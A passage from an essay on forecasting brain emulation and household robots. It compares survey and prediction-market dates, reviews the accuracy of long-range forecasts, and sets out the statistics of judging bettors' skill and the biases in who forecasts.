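A larger group is much less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain stores memories, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. The researchers asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The median answers were:

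| Animal | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years, which jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Someone whose estimate was 2112 would have rounded to 2125, so the human median is less exact than it looks.

The event was also demanding, because the emulation's responses had to be indistinguishable from the original brain's. Eon's virtual fly would not meet this standard, and neither would an emulated human brain that can't learn.

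A median can also hide disagreement among respondents. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode some long-term memories, the median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, though a gap of that size could be chance in such a small group.

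Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied. These low rates are less worrying because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on emulation had no special reason to answer.

### Comparing the dates

| Estimate | Mouse | Human | Spread for the human date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2014 | none | 2064 | 2053–2080, middle half, if it ever happens |
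| Cost-based, 2026 | 2030s | late 2040s | could slip by 20 to 50 years |
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | 2065 | 2125 | 2075–2200, from 10% to 90% |
| Forecasting platform, 2025 | none | 2073 | 2042–2207, middle half |

The medians are easier to compare as probabilities by the same year. The neuroscientists give a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, and the Metaculus forecasters give slightly more than 50%. The main version of Sandberg's model gives roughly 67% if emulation ever happens, or 54% counting the runs that never succeed. Schons gives no probability, but adding a delay of 20 to 50 years to his date of the late 2040s gives a range from the late 2060s to the late 2090s.

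Different definitions explain some of the gap. A generic brain that runs for a few seconds could exist decades before one that nobody can distinguish from a person's. But the groups also seem to disagree about small animals, and those forecasts can be checked soon. Schons expects an accurate fly or fish emulation between about 2029 and 2034, while the neuroscientists see only a 10% chance of emulating the far smaller worm by 2035.

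The worm may be no easier to emulate than the fly. Schons notes that the worm's head swings almost twice its own diameter every second as it crawls, and that researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. A fly emulation could therefore come first without proving the neuroscientists wrong about worms. But if one passes strict tests by 2034, the neuroscientists' dates for the mouse and the human will look too late. If none has passed by 2040, Schons's dates will look worse than Sandberg's.

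### The record of long-range forecasts

No study gives an error rate that a bettor could apply to a date like 2073. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and could learn little from it. Many of the forecasts, such as RAND's "many menial robot services", were too vague to judge, and most came without probabilities. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

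It is also hard to tell what counts as a good score in the studies he assessed. In Albright's case, nobody knows how many of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations a sensible amateur would have got right in 1967. Fye and his colleagues compared forecasts with random guessing and concluded that the long-term ones did worse. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers, but didn't find the random-guess comparison convincing in either study. His doubt seems justified, because it is hard to say how often a random guesser would be right about "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988.

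The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by giving experts a fixed set of answers. For example, he asked whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget, so a random guesser would be right a third of the time. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than he had expected. Most of Tetlock's "long-term" results covered only three to five years, though they are often cited as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years.

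Newer evidence comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", who had excellent records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have now resolved.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Across that and three other AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. On those four questions alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. However, because the four tests involved similar AI models, their results are closer to one piece of evidence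 than to four.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that plants would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The plants removed 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

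The outcome of the 2022 bet fits the idea that people underestimate progress in software and overestimate progress in machinery, though two fields over two years are thin evidence for it. If the idea is right, emulation dates that depend on thousands of microscopes are probably too early, and household robots are hard to judge because they need both software and machinery.

In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer the median of 173 forecasters to any one of them. But individuals didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the median didn't clearly beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rule would be harder to use for robots and emulation, which have few long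 trends to extend.

The institute also checked whether people's accuracy on the short-term questions correlated with their views of the long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. Readers therefore can't use a good record on questions about 2024 to decide whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

AI forecasters do not yet solve the problem. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters still outperform individual AI systems on Metaculus. Some papers report that AI matches the best humans, but they test it on questions that have already resolved, and the answers can leak into what the AI reads. No questions about human brain emulation have resolved yet, so AI forecasters can't be tested on them.

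### How many bets it takes

A record of private bets is even harder to read. Suppose that somebody wins 60% of even-odds bets, which would be an excellent result and earn 20 cents per dollar staked. To tell this bettor from a coin-flipper, we can use a test that wrongly credits a coin-flipper with skill 5% of the time and recognises the skilled bettor 80% of the time. The number of independent bets required is about

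n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Nobody in this field has settled close to 153 bets, and at one a year nobody could in a lifetime.

After 20 bets, the same test requires at least 15 wins. The skilled bettor has only a 13% chance of getting that many, so a mediocre record over 20 bets is almost no evidence of whether a bettor is skilled. About 23 bets are enough to identify someone who wins 75% of the time, but identifying someone who wins 55% of the time would take more than 600.

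The bets must also be independent, and robot bets usually aren't. If someone makes ten bets that all depend on better robot hands, one breakthrough can decide most of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the ten carry as much information as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent bets. Someone who always bet in groups like this would need about 840 bets instead of 153.

### Who forecasts, and on what

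Even a long betting record would be a biased sample, because people bet only when they disagree. In 2022, two forecasters who both saw less than a 10% chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 had little to bet about, so no betting record would show that both were wrong.

Bettors also choose their opponents. Suppose a household robot has a 30% chance of arriving by some date, and a sceptic who gives it 5% bets against enthusiasts at even odds. Over many similar bets, the sceptic would win 70% of the time despite giving a probability six times too low. Winning shows that the sceptic was closer to the truth than the enthusiasts, who may have been easy to beat.

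Someone also has to word the question, which can be difficult. Tournaments include many questions about test scores and hydrogen prices because these are easy to define, but few people have found a good way to ask whether a robot has made a household's life easier. Forecasters may be much better or worse at questions nobody has written than at the ones in tournaments.

Questions about dates can also distort scores. Metaculus has scheduled its emulation question to resolve in 2300, and before then mainly a successful emulation could settle it. Anyone who scores only the date questions that have closed so far will find mostly events that came early, and may wrongly conclude that forecasters are too pessimistic. Questions with a fixed deadline, like Manifold's on household robots, don't have this problem.

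Many of the best-informed forecasters, including researchers, have a stake in the technology. An executive at RealSense, whose cameras help robots see, told Buntz that many homes will have a humanoid, though probably not until 2030. The summary of the brain emulation report says funders can have "outsized impact" and lists projects from $100,000 to over $10 billion. One of the survey's three authors works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death, in case later technology can revive them. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they may encourage early dates, because a company or research field rarely attracts money for a product it says is 100 years away.

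A bettor can allow for this by comparing a forecast from someone with a stake in the answer with one from people who have none. According to *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026), Elon Musk suggested in early 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robot would probably come out by the end of 2027. Musk's pay depends partly on delivering a million robots. A few months earlier, the median forecast of 161 people on Metaculus (2024) was that Optimus would be released to US consumers in May 2029, and their range implies about a 31% chance before 2028. They gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027.
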